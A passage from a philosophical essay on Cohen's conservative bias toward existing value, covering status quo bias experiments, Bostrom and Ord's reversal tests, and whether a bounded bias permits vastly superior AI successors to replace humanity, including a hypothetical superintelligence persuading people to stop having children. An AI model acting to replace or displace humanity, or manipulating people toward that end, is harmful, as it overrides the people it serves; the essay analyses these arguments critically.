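The case is also a problem for Bader's axiological reading of conservatism, on which a thing has additional value because it exists. The thing exists in both histories, so if it is worth 10 and has a premium of 3 for existing, it is worth 13 in both, and the premium gives us no reason to prefer B. The preference makes more sense if our reason concerns losing the thing.

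Another possible explanation is that you imagine yourself at the moment of change and want the thing to be in your future rather than your past. Quigley describes how O'Brien rules this out by specifying when you live. In History A, the thing perishes just after you permanently lose consciousness. In History B, it comes into existence just before you first become conscious. In both histories, it exists for your whole life.

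You might also prefer B because it gets better while A gets worse. To remove that explanation, we could compare two histories in which the level of value never changes. In one, a statue worth 10 exists forever. In the other, the statue perishes and a different statue worth 10 replaces it. A preference for the first history can't come from preferring improvement to decline. But the second statue may have a different kind of value from the first, so this comparison has the same problem as All Souls.

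### Lowering the value until the preference disappears

To measure the bias with O'Brien's case, we lower the thing's value in History B and keep it at 10 in History A. Suppose you still prefer B when the thing is worth 8 there, have no preference at 7 and prefer A at 6. You would then give up 3 units of value to avoid the destruction of something worth 10. If the same reason applies when someone offers a replacement, the premium is 3 and the threshold is 13. If Quigley is right that the preference is weak, many people would switch to A well before the value in B fell to 7.

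This method can't measure a premium larger than the thing's own value. With a premium of 12, you should prefer B even if the thing there were worth nothing. That would mean it was worse for a statue to exist for an eternity and then perish than for nothing of value ever to exist. This is hard to believe, so if the premium measures how bad a thing's destruction is, it should be smaller than the thing's value, which would keep a multiplier below 2. The limit doesn't apply if the premium reflects a duty, since it can be very wrong to kill someone even though it is good that they lived.

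Infinite time causes a further problem. Suppose the thing is worth 10 a year in History A and 9.99 a year in History B. The difference of 0.01 a year reaches 3 after 300 years and keeps growing. So if the thing's destruction counts as a single loss of 3, you should prefer A however small the reduction in B. Suppose instead that the thing lasts a century in each history. If you have no preference when it is worth 7 a year in B, you would be giving up 300 units, not 3, to avoid its destruction. But now the thing also ends in B, so the histories no longer differ in the way the test requires. We can avoid these problems by treating 10 as the value of the thing as a whole, however long it lasts, but people who answer the question may not think of value that way.

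### A reason against destruction

Mirrored Histories leaves open one important rival to Cohen's thesis, which we can call the mere destruction view: we have a reason against destroying valuable things as such, but no further reason to favour things because they already exist. O'Brien, whose case suggests this explanation, thinks it deserves consideration in its own right. It is close to Cohen's own wording, since he wrote that we have reason to regret the destruction of a valuable thing "as such".

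Both views favour History B, but they can give different thresholds for replacement. Suppose that a statue worth 10 will perish eventually whatever we do. If Cohen's bias has a multiplier of 1.3, we should replace the statue only with something worth more than 13. Now suppose that, on the mere destruction view, each destruction is a loss of 30 per cent of the thing's value. The statue's destruction will be a loss of 3 whether it happens now or later, so that loss doesn't count against replacing it now. But if the replacement will also perish, we must subtract 30 per cent of its value, so it must be worth more than about 14.3 for the remainder to exceed 10. If the replacement would last forever, it only needs to be worth more than 10.

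The mere destruction view also gives us a reason not to make things that won't last. A sandcastle worth 10 would count as only 7 because the tide will destroy it. Cohen's thesis doesn't have this consequence, because there is nothing to preserve before we build the sandcastle. Cases about what to create could therefore help distinguish the two views, but a preference for History B can't.

### From one object to all of them

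Suppose these problems have solutions, and your answers show a conservative bias with a premium of about 3 for a statue worth 10. Bader's question about how the premium depends on value would remain open. Your answers would fit a fixed margin of 3, a multiplier of 1.3, or a premium that grows with the square root of value. We could try to distinguish these rules by repeating the test with a masterpiece worth 1,000.

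| Rule | Premium for the masterpiece | Value in History B at which the preference disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed margin | 3 | 997 |
| Square root | 30 | 970 |
| Proportional margin | 300 | 700 |

Many people could probably say whether the point at which they would switch is nearer to 997 or 700, though few could tell 997 from 970. Establishing that the masterpiece is worth a hundred ordinary statues is harder. If we ask how many ordinary statues a curator should let burn to save it, the answer will already include people's premiums for existing value. Asking whether we should create the masterpiece or some number of ordinary statues would avoid that problem, provided that a thing's value matches our reasons to create it.

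The masterpiece will probably also be older and rarer than the statue, and more people will love it. Each difference could affect the premium, so we couldn't attribute the result to value alone. We could hold them constant by comparing two statues by the same sculptor, made in the same year and equally loved, but that would give us a rule only for statues of that sort. The differences are greater still between statues and people. *Against Conservatism About Value* suggests that even a penalty of 1,000 is too small to explain why parents shouldn't exchange their child for a happier one, and a penalty that large would be absurd for most statues. We could draw a curve through our judgments about an office, a statue and a child, but we would have no reason to expect it to fit our judgment about a college.

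## Experiments on attachment to the status quo

Psychologists and economists have measured how reluctant people are to give up what they already have, though usually with everyday objects rather than something like a college. In the best-known experiments, Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler gave mugs to some participants and offered others the chance to buy one. Gal (2006), in *A psychological law of inertia and the illusion of loss aversion*, reports that the owners wanted around $7 for a mug and the buyers would pay only around $3. This gap is called the endowment effect. The owners were chosen at random, so we can't explain the gap by supposing that they already liked mugs more.

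If the owners are conservatives about their mugs, their threshold for exchanging one for money is $7. Their multiplier is 7/3 if the mug is worth only the $3 that buyers offered, but other assumptions about its worth give very different premiums.

| What the mug is worth without a premium | Premium | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| $3, the buyers' price | $4 | 2.33 |
| $5, halfway between the prices | $2 | 1.4 |
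| $7, the owners' price | $0 | 1 |

The last row would be right if having a mug in front of them helped the owners see what it was worth. The first row would be right if the buyers' price was accurate, but buyers may, out of habit, offer less than they would really pay. So the experiment has the same weakness as judgments about Cohen's cases. It measures the threshold without separating the thing's value from its premium.

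### Choosing what is already in place

Other experiments measure how often people keep an option because it is already in place. In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) gave questionnaires about imaginary decisions to 486 students, mostly in the first year of a business degree. In one question, the student inherits a large sum and chooses among four investments. In other versions, much of the inheritance is already in one of the four, and changing it costs almost nothing. When all four options were new, 32 per cent of students chose municipal bonds, compared with 47 per cent when the money was already in bonds and 21 per cent when it was in something else. The groups were small (one had 19 students), but most of the options in the study followed the same pattern.

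Samuelson and Zeckhauser pooled all the answers and estimated that the option already in place gets 17 percentage points plus 0.83 times the share it would have got on equal terms. If two options would split people evenly, the one already in place gets about 59 per cent. An option that only 10 per cent would choose on equal terms gets about 25 per cent, so three-quarters of people would still abandon it. The bias was weaker where preferences were stronger, as we would expect if it is bounded. But these percentages measure how many people keep an option, not how much better an alternative must be to persuade any one person to switch.

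Another of their questions comes closer to measuring a premium. Students imagined running a consulting firm that could move between an older building and a newer, more convenient one, with all expenses paid. Those in the newer building wanted an average rent cut of 22.4 per cent to leave it. Those in the older building would pay an increase equivalent to only 10.1 per cent to move to the newer one. The first figure is 2.2 times the second, similar to the ratio for the mugs.

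However, these prices are for the difference between two offices, whereas the mug prices are for a whole mug. Samuelson and Zeckhauser take the midpoint, about 16 per cent of the rent, as the true value of the difference, which leaves a reluctance to move worth about 6 per cent of the rent. If the present office is worth what the firm pays for it, a replacement at the same rent would have to be worth about 1.06 times as much. A ratio of 2.2 between two prices can therefore come from a very mild conservative bias.

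Samuelson and Zeckhauser also studied Harvard employees' actual choices of health insurance. Among employees aged 42 to 51, 43.1 per cent of those who had enrolled before 1980 were in the long-established Blue Cross plan, compared with 22.7 per cent of recent enrollees. Only about 3 per cent of all employees changed plans in a typical year. Some may have stayed to keep their doctors, which is not a bias. When Blue Cross introduced a cheaper plan that preserved the choice of doctor, 466 members moved to it in a single year. This fits the earlier suggestion that people more readily accept a replacement that closely resembles the original.

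More than thirty years later, Xiao, Piara and colleagues repeated four of the questions with online samples of 311 and 316 Americans in *Revisiting the status quo bias* (2021). They found the bias in questions about safety budgets, investments and college jobs, but little or none in a question about the colour of a new car. They suggest that changing the colour involves almost no trouble or expense, whereas people may imagine some in the other cases even when the question doesn't mention any. Someone offered a job at another college might think about moving house and making new friends. Those burdens would make the new job less valuable to them, so we shouldn't count them as part of a premium for the old one.

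### How large the gap is

Tuncel and Hammitt (2014), in *A new meta-analysis on the WTP/WTA disparity*, combined studies that asked for both a selling price and a buying price for the same good. On average, selling prices were 3.28 times buying prices. The ratio was 5.09 for health and safety, 6.23 for environmental goods, and lower for ordinary goods sold in shops. It was also lower among students, so experiments on students may understate the gap for everyone else.

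The gap shrank when participants had experience valuing the good, either in real markets or through repeated trials. A critic of Cohen might conclude that the endowment effect is a mistake made through inexperience. Cohen could answer that experienced dealers have learned to see their stock merely as vessels of value, which is the attitude he was criticising. The effect of experience doesn't settle who is right. But Tuncel and Hammitt also found a smaller gap in studies designed so that participants did best by answering honestly. That is harder for a conservative to explain, because a real attachment shouldn't weaken when people gain nothing by exaggerating it.

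The gap is also smaller in recent studies, and changes in method explain only part of the decline. *The Endowment Effect* (Ericson and Fuster, 2013) describes doubts in the literature about how robust the effect is in the laboratory and how much it matters outside it.

Kahneman and his colleagues explained the gap by loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains of the same size. Economists measure this with a coefficient, λ. If λ is 2, losing $10 weighs as heavily as gaining $20. The most famous estimate, 2.25, came from 25 graduate students. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955, with a 95 per cent probability that the true figure lies between 1.820 and 2.102. In a working paper on the same data, Brown and colleagues (2021) report individual estimates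 from 0.04 to over 23, with a median of 1.69 and about 94 per cent above 1.

The average also depends on which studies one includes. Brown and colleagues mention an earlier analysis of gambles with both gains and losses that found only 1.31, and one of consumers' brand choices that found between 1.49 and 1.73. According to *Mimicry without understanding* (2026), a study of decision biases in language models, Yechiam and Zeif re-analysed Brown and colleagues' data and found hardly any loss aversion (1.07) for gambles with gains and losses of equal size in no particular order.

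### What λ would mean for a statue

Even a reliable figure for λ wouldn't be enough to determine Cohen's multiplier. Suppose λ is 2 and someone offers to replace a statue worth 10 with one worth 12. If the owner considers only the change in beauty, there is a gain of 2 and no loss, so loss aversion gives no reason to refuse. If the owner counts the whole first statue as a loss and the whole second one as a gain, the new statue must be worth more than 20 to outweigh the loss. Which description applies depends on whether the owner cares about beauty or about the particular thing that has it, and λ doesn't measure that.

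Psychologists who believe in loss aversion mostly expect the first description to fit cases like this. Gal quotes Novemsky and Kahneman as saying that shoppers are unlikely to feel loss aversion when they exchange a good for a nearly identical one. Loss aversion would then be weakest in Cohen's own example. It could better explain reluctance about All Souls, where the improved college gains 5 units of scholarship but loses 4 units of old customs. If losses count double (λ = 2), the lost customs count as 8 and outweigh the gain.

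Loss aversion may not explain the endowment effect. *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion* (Chapman, Dean and colleagues, 2023) reports four surveys, representative of American adults, in which 4,000 people gave selling and buying prices for lottery tickets, with real money at stake. The usual gap between the two prices appeared, but there was little evidence that it was related to people's loss aversion in gambles. People's selling prices were also, at best, weakly correlated with their buying prices. So we shouldn't assume that each person has a multiplier of about 3 that they apply to whatever they own.

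Gal's own explanation is inertia. He asked 110 undergraduates to imagine owning a quarter minted in Denver or Philadelphia and being able to swap it, with no real effort, for one minted in the other city. More than 85 per cent kept their coin, although nobody would lose anything by swapping. Gal argues that people need a motive to change anything, and that they often have no clear preference between two options. Someone may have no definite preference between a mug and any sum from $3 to $7, and so will neither buy the mug at $4 nor sell it at $6.

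On this view, the gap between buying and selling prices measures how vague people's preferences are, and the conservative has mistaken that vagueness for extra value placed on what people already have. Gal acknowledges a finding that is hard to square with this. Dubourg, Jones-Lee and Loomes asked people for the highest price they would definitely pay and the lowest they would definitely not pay, then asked the equivalent questions about selling. The whole range of buying prices tended to lie well below the range of selling prices, so this sort of vagueness couldn't account for the entire gap. Gal replies that these ranges are not the same as the range over which someone has no clear preference between the mug and the money.

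### Whether the ratios hold at high stakes

Cohen was concerned with larger losses than that of a mug, so it matters whether these results extend to them. In gambles, people may not be loss averse when the stakes are small. FORRT's *Moderating Loss Aversion*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records five studies by Zeif and Yechiam in which 2,001 participants showed no loss aversion for small amounts when gains and losses appeared symmetrically and in random order. Collins (2019), in *The case against loss aversion*, similarly concludes that the effect appears mostly when the stakes are large enough to matter.

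But higher stakes don't always mean a higher ratio. *Salary Matching and Pay Cut Reduction for Job Seekers with Loss Aversion* (2025) estimates that λ is 1.123, using data on Korean workers who changed jobs. This means that a given amount of pay matters only about 12 per cent more when it is part of a cut than a rise. People's salaries matter much more to them than a mug does, yet this ratio is far lower than 2.33.

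The high ratios for health and safety point the other way, but they are hard to interpret because people can't pay more than they have. Someone with savings of $50,000 can pay little more than that for a treatment that will save their life, even with some borrowing. The same person might refuse $1 million to give the treatment up. That is a ratio of at least about twenty, and it could arise without any bias toward the status quo. As the thing at stake becomes more important, the price people demand to give it up may rise without limit, while the price they can pay for it is limited by their budget. A very high ratio for something irreplaceable could therefore reflect how little money people have.

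We can't extrapolate these ratios to a college or a species, because they vary with the type of good, the method and the participants' experience, and they don't rise or fall steadily with the stakes.

### From what people do to what they should do

Even if better experiments found a stable ratio, with people everywhere refusing to give up a statue for anything less than twice as good, this would be evidence of how people behave and would not establish Cohen's claim that the bias is right. A quarter minted in Denver has no final value that one minted in Philadelphia lacks, and nobody would say that it deserves to be cherished. If people cling to their coins anyway, some of their reluctance to give up a Tintoretto probably has nothing to do with the painting's merits either.

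Nebel makes a similar point with a genie who offers to switch British traffic to the right-hand side of the road. The genie would change every sign and every driver's memory, and the switch would cause no costs or accidents. Many people would say that the present arrangement gives Parliament no reason to refuse. Nebel concludes that being the status quo is not in itself a reason to keep something. He instead defends a preference for the status quo where it preserves something valuable.

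The Book of Job, another of his examples, includes both kinds of loss. After allowing Satan to destroy Job's family and wealth, God gives him ten more children and twice as many animals as before. If the animals mattered only as wealth, the new ones more than compensate Job, but he still has reason to prefer that his first children had lived.

Experimenters could try to separate inertia from attachment to an object's final value. They could measure how reluctant people are to exchange a small painting for something better, and compare this with their reluctance to exchange something they want equally but value only for its usefulness, such as a voucher. If the multiplier were 1.4 for the voucher and 2 for the painting, inertia might explain the first 1.4, and only the rest could be a response to the painting's final value. But people might also be more reluctant to give up the painting because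 its value is harder to judge, and we would still need an argument that the extra reluctance was the right amount.

### The reversal tests

In *The Reversal Test* (2006), the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a way to detect status quo bias in ethical arguments. They considered people who oppose technologies that would make humans more intelligent. Most of these people would also oppose making humans less intelligent, so they seem to think that our current level of intelligence is the best, or at least that any move from it would be for the worse. It would be a remarkable coincidence if they were right, so Bostrom and Ord hold that they should explain why no change in either direction would be an improvement. If they can't, we have reason to suspect them of status quo bias. Explanations such as the burden of making the change or uncertainty about its effects can be good enough,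 so failing the test is evidence of irrational bias but not proof.

Cohen knew of Bostrom and Ord's reversal test and replied in a footnote that it didn't apply to him. Their article considered only whether the consequences of enhancement would be good overall, and left open whether there might be moral constraints on bringing them about. Cohen admitted that conservatives give up value, so he didn't have to explain why present things would happen to be the best possible.

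Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu still suspected that Cohen's conservatism reflects status quo bias, and the footnote does not address their main worry. A psychological tendency that makes us reluctant to change anything could produce the feeling that we owe something to existing things just as easily as the belief that they are best.

Nebel agrees with them that conservatism manifests the bias, but denies that this makes it irrational. He first rewords the test to cover preferences as well as beliefs about consequences, so that Cohen can't avoid it. He also doubts that Cohen can separate duties from consequences so sharply. Suppose you could save two drowning strangers only by taking a lifebuoy from your mother, who would then drown. Nebel thinks the outcome in which you leave her the lifebuoy may be better overall, even though more people die, partly because you act rightly. In the same way,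 the world may be better in one respect when we preserve what we have reason to preserve. Oddly, conservatives with Cohen's "expensive taste" would then regain some of the value they sacrifice by acting well.

Nebel then argues that conservatives can pass the test. Someone who opposes both higher and lower intelligence can say that either change would damage or destroy something valuable that exists now, such as our ways of life. This is a reason to stay where we are even if our current level isn't the best. Nebel calls it only a partial rescue, since the reasons for greater intelligence may still be stronger.

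### What the tests reveal about the premium

The reversal test therefore challenges the size of the premium more than its existence. An owner who refuses to exchange a statue worth 10 for one worth 8 or one worth 12 can explain both refusals with any premium of at least 2. To learn more, we would have to keep improving the offer, as with Sass's two buildings. The owner could explain each refusal by saying that the existing statue would be destroyed, but that reason would have to justify a larger sacrifice each time.

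There is some room to doubt that the premium exists. If inertia explained all our reluctance in cases like Cohen's, those cases would no longer support his view. He would still have the argument from cherishing, but that relies on intuition too. However, a critic would have to show that inertia explains all of the reluctance, while much weaker evidence is enough to make us doubt that our reluctance is a good guide to how strong the bias should be.

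Bostrom and Ord's second test, the double reversal test, is more informative about size. In it, a chemical in the water supply is about to lower everyone's intelligence, and a permanent therapy would raise it by just enough to compensate. Most people would approve of the therapy, since it keeps things as they are. Years later the chemical begins to disappear, and everyone will become more intelligent unless we undo the therapy. If we wouldn't undo it, Bostrom and Ord think we have a strong reason to favour the same increase even if there had never been a chemical.

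A conservative may seem to be caught here. If our present way of life is worth protecting from a rise in intelligence, it should be worth protecting when the rise comes from cleaner water. But the two choices differ in other ways. Let g be the benefit of the increase, t the cost and risk of introducing the therapy, and h the harm of undoing it. With no chemical in the water, a conservative should refuse the therapy if

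Δ + t > g,

where Δ is the premium of our present way of life. Once the therapy is in place and the water is clearing, the same person should leave it alone if

g + h > Δ.

Both conditions hold when the premium lies between g − t and g + h. If the benefit is 5, introducing the therapy costs 1 and undoing it would do 2 units of harm, someone who gives both answers can have any premium between 4 and 7. This range narrows as the costs get smaller. If introducing the therapy cost nothing and undoing it did no harm, the premium would have to be both more and less than 5, so no conservative could consistently give both answers. A test designed to expose the bias can therefore also set limits on its size, if we know the other costs and can measure them in the same units as the benefit.

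### Asking about the end of humanity

*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber, 2019) is closer to the question of whether anything should replace human beings than the experiments on mugs and offices are. It reports surveys of 2,507 people in Britain and the United States. Participants compared a world without a catastrophe, one in which a catastrophe kills most people, and one in which it kills everyone. They thought that we should prevent human extinction, but most did not find it uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that left some survivors who could recover.

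More participants found extinction uniquely bad when it involved less direct harm to those alive, when the researchers prompted them to think about the long term, or when they learned that humanity would otherwise have had a utopian future. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people mostly focus on the immediate deaths and suffering, but do think that the quality of the future matters.

Someone who cared only about the total amount of happiness would also think it worse to lose a utopia than an ordinary future, so this isn't evidence of a conservative bias toward humanity. The two views disagree when somebody else would enjoy the utopia in our place, but these surveys were about catastrophes with no successor to humanity. They varied how good our own future would be. To measure the premium, a survey would have to vary how much better a replacement would be.

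A survey could test how much better a replacement must be by describing a future in which people gradually stop having children and AI successors take over, so that nobody is killed. Different groups of participants would read that the successors' lives were as good as ours, 10 per cent better, twice as good or a thousand times as good. If most people rejected the replacement when the successors' lives were twice as good but accepted it when they were a thousand times as good, their bias would be bounded. If the share who rejected it stayed about the same at every level, they might be giving humanity lexical priority.

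Participants might also not believe the description. Someone who doubts that an AI can be happy will read "a thousand times as good" as a thousand times nothing, and will refuse every offer even without a conservative bias. Researchers would need to ask participants how valuable they thought the successors' lives would be. They could also have another group read about happier humans from another planet, since doubts about machine consciousness couldn't explain a refusal to make way for them.

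## Whether the bias survives vastly superior AI successors

A survey can only cover successors up to some limit, such as a thousand times as good as us, but an argument can apply to successors of any value. Let H be the value of humanity, Δ(H) its conservative premium, and S the value of an AI successor that would replace it.

1. The bias is bounded, so the threshold H + Δ(H) is finite.
2. There is no upper limit to how valuable an AI successor could be.
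3. So some possible successor is worth more than H + Δ(H), and the bias is not a sufficient reason to keep humanity instead of that successor.

If AI successors could be better than humanity without limit, some possible successor would meet any finite threshold for replacement. Where humanity's value is H, a successor worth H + c + 1 exceeds a fixed margin of c, and one worth (k + 1)H exceeds a multiplier of k. Cohen accepted that the bias is finite when he wrote "within limits". If there is also no limit to how much better successors could be, his conservatism allows a sufficiently valuable one to replace humanity.

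The argument is about possible successors, though physics may limit the real ones. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) reports estimates by longtermists, who give great moral weight to the far future. If planet-sized computers powered by stars ran simulated worlds, there could be 10⁴⁵ digital people per century in our galaxy and at least 10⁵⁸ in the universe. Carl Sagan calculated that 500 trillion people could still live on Earth if humanity lasted another 10 million years at a constant population. If every life is worth the same, the digital total for the universe is worth about 2 × 10⁴³ times the human one. These figures are speculative, and Torres doesn't think the absence of such people would be a loss. But even if the digital estimate is too high by a factor of a trillion trillion, no multiplier yet suggested for the bias comes close to the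 remaining ratio.

### One multiplier for everything

Quigley illustrated the bias with multipliers of 1.2 and 3, and a successor worth a million times as much as humanity exceeds both. Suppose a conservative raises the multiplier to 2 million. The bias then favors keeping humanity over that successor, but a town with a market hall worth 10 must also keep it unless a new hall would be worth more than 20 million, which would in effect rule out rebuilding. A single multiplier large enough to protect humanity is therefore too large for ordinary decisions. A fixed margin has the same problem, because one wide enough to rule out the successor would also rule out ever replacing a mug.

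The dilemma assumes that the multiplier is the same for everything. The convex premium from the burning museum example, x²/100, avoids the dilemma. If a statue is worth 10 and a person 1,000, the premium is 1 for the statue and 10,000 for the person.

| Existing thing | Its own value | Premium | How many times better a replacement must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| A statue | 10 | 1 | 1.1 |
| One person | 1,000 | 10,000 | 11 |
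| Humanity, counted as one thing | 8 × 10¹² | 6.4 × 10²³ | about 80 billion |

This rule makes statues easy to replace, but it protects humanity from a successor a million times better only if we count humanity as one thing. If we count eight billion people separately, the premiums add up to ten times humanity's value, which the successor easily exceeds. It would be odd if our survival depended on how we count.

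A conservative might instead add up the premiums of everything that AI successors would displace. Suppose value is measured in good human lives, and each of eight billion people gets a premium of 1,000 lives. If each of 10,000 cultures and ten million species gets a premium of a billion lives, the total is about 10¹⁶, nearly all of it from the species. Successors with 10⁵⁸ lives would still be worth 10⁴² times as much. The total could be infinite only if one of the premiums were infinite or if infinitely many valuable things existed. Giving every possible group of people its own premium would push the total above 10⁵⁸, since eight billion people form more than 10 to the power of two billion groups, but hardly any of those groups is valuable in its own right.

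### The case for replacement

In *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), the philosopher Derek Shiller argued that once we can design artificial creatures that live significantly better lives than ours and use resources more efficiently, we should engineer our own extinction and leave the resources to them. He assumes that we will be able to give artificial minds any morally relevant trait, including consciousness and the capacity to fall in love, and to leave out our vices and the decline that comes with age.

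Shiller starts from a principle that most people accept. We should not benefit ourselves a little by making life much worse for future generations, even if our choice also changes which people will exist. He thinks this commits us to making future generations much better off when we would sacrifice comparatively little. A choice that determines who will exist cannot make any particular future person worse off, so the principle must concern overall levels of well-being, and it is hard to see why it would apply only to lowering them. And if only harms counted, we would have to reject nearly every large policy, because nearly all do some harm in the far future.

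Shiller counts a replacement as better if it produces more well-being from the same resources. If the land and energy that support one human life with a well-being of 60 could support fifty artificial lives at 90, replacement would multiply well-being by 75. He doesn't think improving human beings would do as well, since our bodies are hard to modify and would still need food and space. If our imperfections make our lives better, designers could give the successors the right amount of imperfection. He considers it about as plausible that we should replace all other animals too, so species belong in the sum of premiums.

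This calculation omits Cohen's premium. Shiller counts harms to ourselves, which he expects to be low because the last humans could live comfortably among their artificial progeny, but he doesn't count the loss of humanity as a valuable thing. If we include that loss, the gain from replacement has to exceed a threshold, though a 75-fold gain would exceed a threefold threshold.

Shiller also thinks the reason for replacement grows stronger because the benefits continue through every later generation. As with the market hall, even a small yearly gain would eventually outweigh a loss that counts only once. To avoid this conclusion, the conservative has to apply a multiplier to humanity's whole future, so that the loss also grows with time.

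Shiller considers attachment to our species but thinks we should try to set it aside, because similar attachments produce biases in favour of our own sex or race. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because someone who favours their own race treats existing people unfairly, whereas declining to create successors wrongs nobody who exists. Shiller could reply that we already accept duties to people who don't yet exist, but those duties concern what the future will be like for whoever is in it. They don't by themselves show that humans should not be in it.

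His conclusion is also milder than the paper's title suggests. He rejects force, leaves people free to have children, and allows that we might do nothing wrong by staying. He claims only that stepping aside would be the good and decent thing to do.

Other advocates of succession use different measures. Richard Sutton, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, suggests in the talk abstract *The future of AI* that we can view AI as "the inevitable next big step" in the universe's development and should embrace it with courage and pride. He compared AIs to children in an interview and, when asked about AIs wiping out humanity, replied, "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA" (excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*). Google co-founder Larry Page has called digital life a natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, according to Tech Policy Press' *Digital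 Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*.

Neither remark establishes how much better the successors would be. Something inevitable can still be a loss, as our own deaths are. Cohen's argument also doesn't require DNA to be sacred, just as it doesn't require marble to be sacred for a statue to be worth keeping. The comparison with children is better, because children do take their parents' place, but parents don't normally die so that their children can replace them.

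Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI research company, comes closer to giving a threshold. He describes a "worthy successor" as an entity that exceeds all of humanity in capability, intelligence, ability to survive and "(subsequently)" moral value, as quoted in TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*. He has also called creating one "the great (and ultimately, only) moral aim" of artificial general intelligence. If exceeding humanity's value is enough, existing value gets no premium. The word "subsequently" suggests that moral value follows from the other traits, which isn't obvious, since a system could be more intelligent than us and survive longer without feeling anything.

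A comment on the forum post *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism* poses a dilemma for opponents of succession. If they say what makes things valuable, replacing humans might turn out to be objectively best. If they refuse to say, and hold that everyone may pursue their own desires, they can't object when AI researchers and then AIs do so. Cohen's view offers a third answer, that we can know what makes things valuable and still have reason not to maximise it. But if the bias is bounded, this answer works only until the successors are valuable enough to outweigh the bias.

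### Killing people and letting humanity end

One can resist the argument from unlimited superiority by denying that improvement is the right kind of reason to replace people. If people have a status that no total of value outweighs, as Bader and Nebel suggest, then nobody may kill eight billion people to make room for other beings, however much better they would be.

The best objection is that humanity can end without anyone violating this status. Torres distinguishes the process of Going Extinct from the resulting state of Being Extinct. A superintelligent AI might persuade everyone, by honest argument, not to have children, so that humanity dies out over about 120 years. Torres holds, with some qualifications, that extinction is bad only to the extent that the process causes suffering or cuts lives short, so an end of this kind need not be bad. Torres also quotes Elizabeth Finneron-Burns,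 who argues from contractualism, the view that an act is wrong if it breaks rules that nobody could reasonably reject. On that view, extinction without involuntary harm to living people would not be wrong. Shiller proposes generations of artificial progeny, or a human population that gradually dwindles.

The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes" because future happiness would be lost. That objection disappears if happier successors take our place, so the case against such a replacement has to rest mostly on the conservative bias.

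| How humanity ends | Other reasons against it | What is left for the bias to do |
|---|---|---|
| AI successors kill everyone | Rights, suffering and lost years of life | Very little |
| Governments forbid people to have children | Reproductive freedom | Some |
| People choose to have fewer children for centuries | Perhaps the loneliness of the last generations | Nearly everything |
| A disaster is ending humanity anyway, and AI successors inherit the Earth | None against the succession itself | Nothing, because refusing a successor would not save us |

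Humanity could end voluntarily without everyone agreeing to it. Torres points out that humanity will disappear if fertility stays below replacement, and that the smallest population able to sustain itself may be anywhere from 150 to 40,000 people. If each generation were half as large as the one before and lasted thirty years, eight billion people would fall below 40,000 after 18 generations, or roughly 540 years, and below 150 after 26, or roughly 780 years. No generation would decide to replace humanity, since each would only have fewer children, like the gardener who replaces one rosebush at a time. So to count against this kind of ending, the premium has to belong to humanity as a lasting whole, and people would have to keep track of its decline for centuries. Giving future people premiums of their own wouldn't help, because Cohen extended the bias only to future things that will exist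 whatever we do, which excludes children whom nobody chooses to have.

Status also protects humanity less once the successors exist, since they would presumably have it too. Suppose a trillion of them need energy that eight billion humans are using. Their superiority is still not a reason to let us die, but the number of lives at stake might be, just as a surgeon may treat five patients before one. This wouldn't permit the successors to kill us, but it might permit them, or us, to give them the next power station's output. People who rely on status to protect humanity therefore have a reason to object before anyone creates beings whose needs would compete with ours.

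### Humanity's own value and our attachment to it

If each person's status doesn't rule out a voluntary end to humanity, perhaps humanity itself is worth preserving. Frick (2020), in *On the survival of humanity*, contrasts two reasons for ensuring that humanity survives. One is that we should maximise the number of happy lives. The other is that humanity has final value, and sustaining it is the appropriate response to that value. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, groups Frick with Cohen because both treat humanity as something we should conserve.

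If humanity's final value isn't a sum of happy lives, 10⁵⁸ digital lives don't contain more of it, so this reason for keeping humanity doesn't become an argument for replacing it when the numbers are large. The digital lives may have value of their own, and we would still have to weigh that against humanity's value, but we couldn't do so just by counting lives.

Frick's distinction gives us a reason to preserve humanity, but doesn't determine how strong that reason is. The reason is plausible by comparison with great works of art and natural wonders, which most people would sacrifice if enough were at stake. Most of us would let a famous canyon flood to save a city. If humanity is valuable in the same way but to a far greater degree, we have a very strong reason to preserve it, but not an unlimited one. If a civilisation of AI successors also had final value, the same kind of reason would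 support keeping them after they replaced us.

Shiller raises a different problem. If preserving a species has value in itself, he thinks a fairly token number of individuals would probably be enough. He would accept small human communities for the sake of diversity, while most resources went to artificial creatures. So the final value of humanity may give us a reason to prevent our extinction without giving us much reason to prevent a decline to forty thousand people, which would be a fall of 99.9995 per cent from the present population. A defender of Frick's view could reply that we also value humanity's great cities, thousands of languages and varied ways of life, very few of which a token population would sustain.

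Attachment is a separate reason for the bias, and it weakens in a different way. Scheffler, whom Torres quotes, thinks extinction shocks us partly because so much of what we value would disappear with us, including singing, friendship, family celebrations and jokes. That explains why people would be reluctant to leave behind an empty planet, but it less clearly explains reluctance about successors who sing and tell jokes. Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, argues that artificial offspring could make our lives more meaningful, partly because they could provide a "collective afterlife", a set of human-like lives that go on after we die. If our attachment is to such lives continuing, AI successors might satisfy it.

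Nebel similarly imagines that people lose the capacity for sexual pleasure but become better able to enjoy intellectual pleasure. He thinks the loss would be regrettable in itself, even if people felt better overall. Here we are attached to a type of experience, not to any particular instance of it. We would have much to regret if our successors felt only pleasures unknown to us, and less if they kept ours and added others. But those attached to particular people and places, or to the continuation of their own families, would still lose what they care about.

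A slow decline also makes attachment an unreliable safeguard. If each generation is half as large as the one before, only about eight million people will remain after ten generations. Unless each of them is a thousand times as attached to humanity as people are today, total attachment will be much smaller, and many may by then feel closer to the AIs they grew up with. Attachment would therefore protect humanity least when it was closest to extinction, whereas a reason based on final value would not weaken as the population shrank.

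### A higher price for one kind of thing

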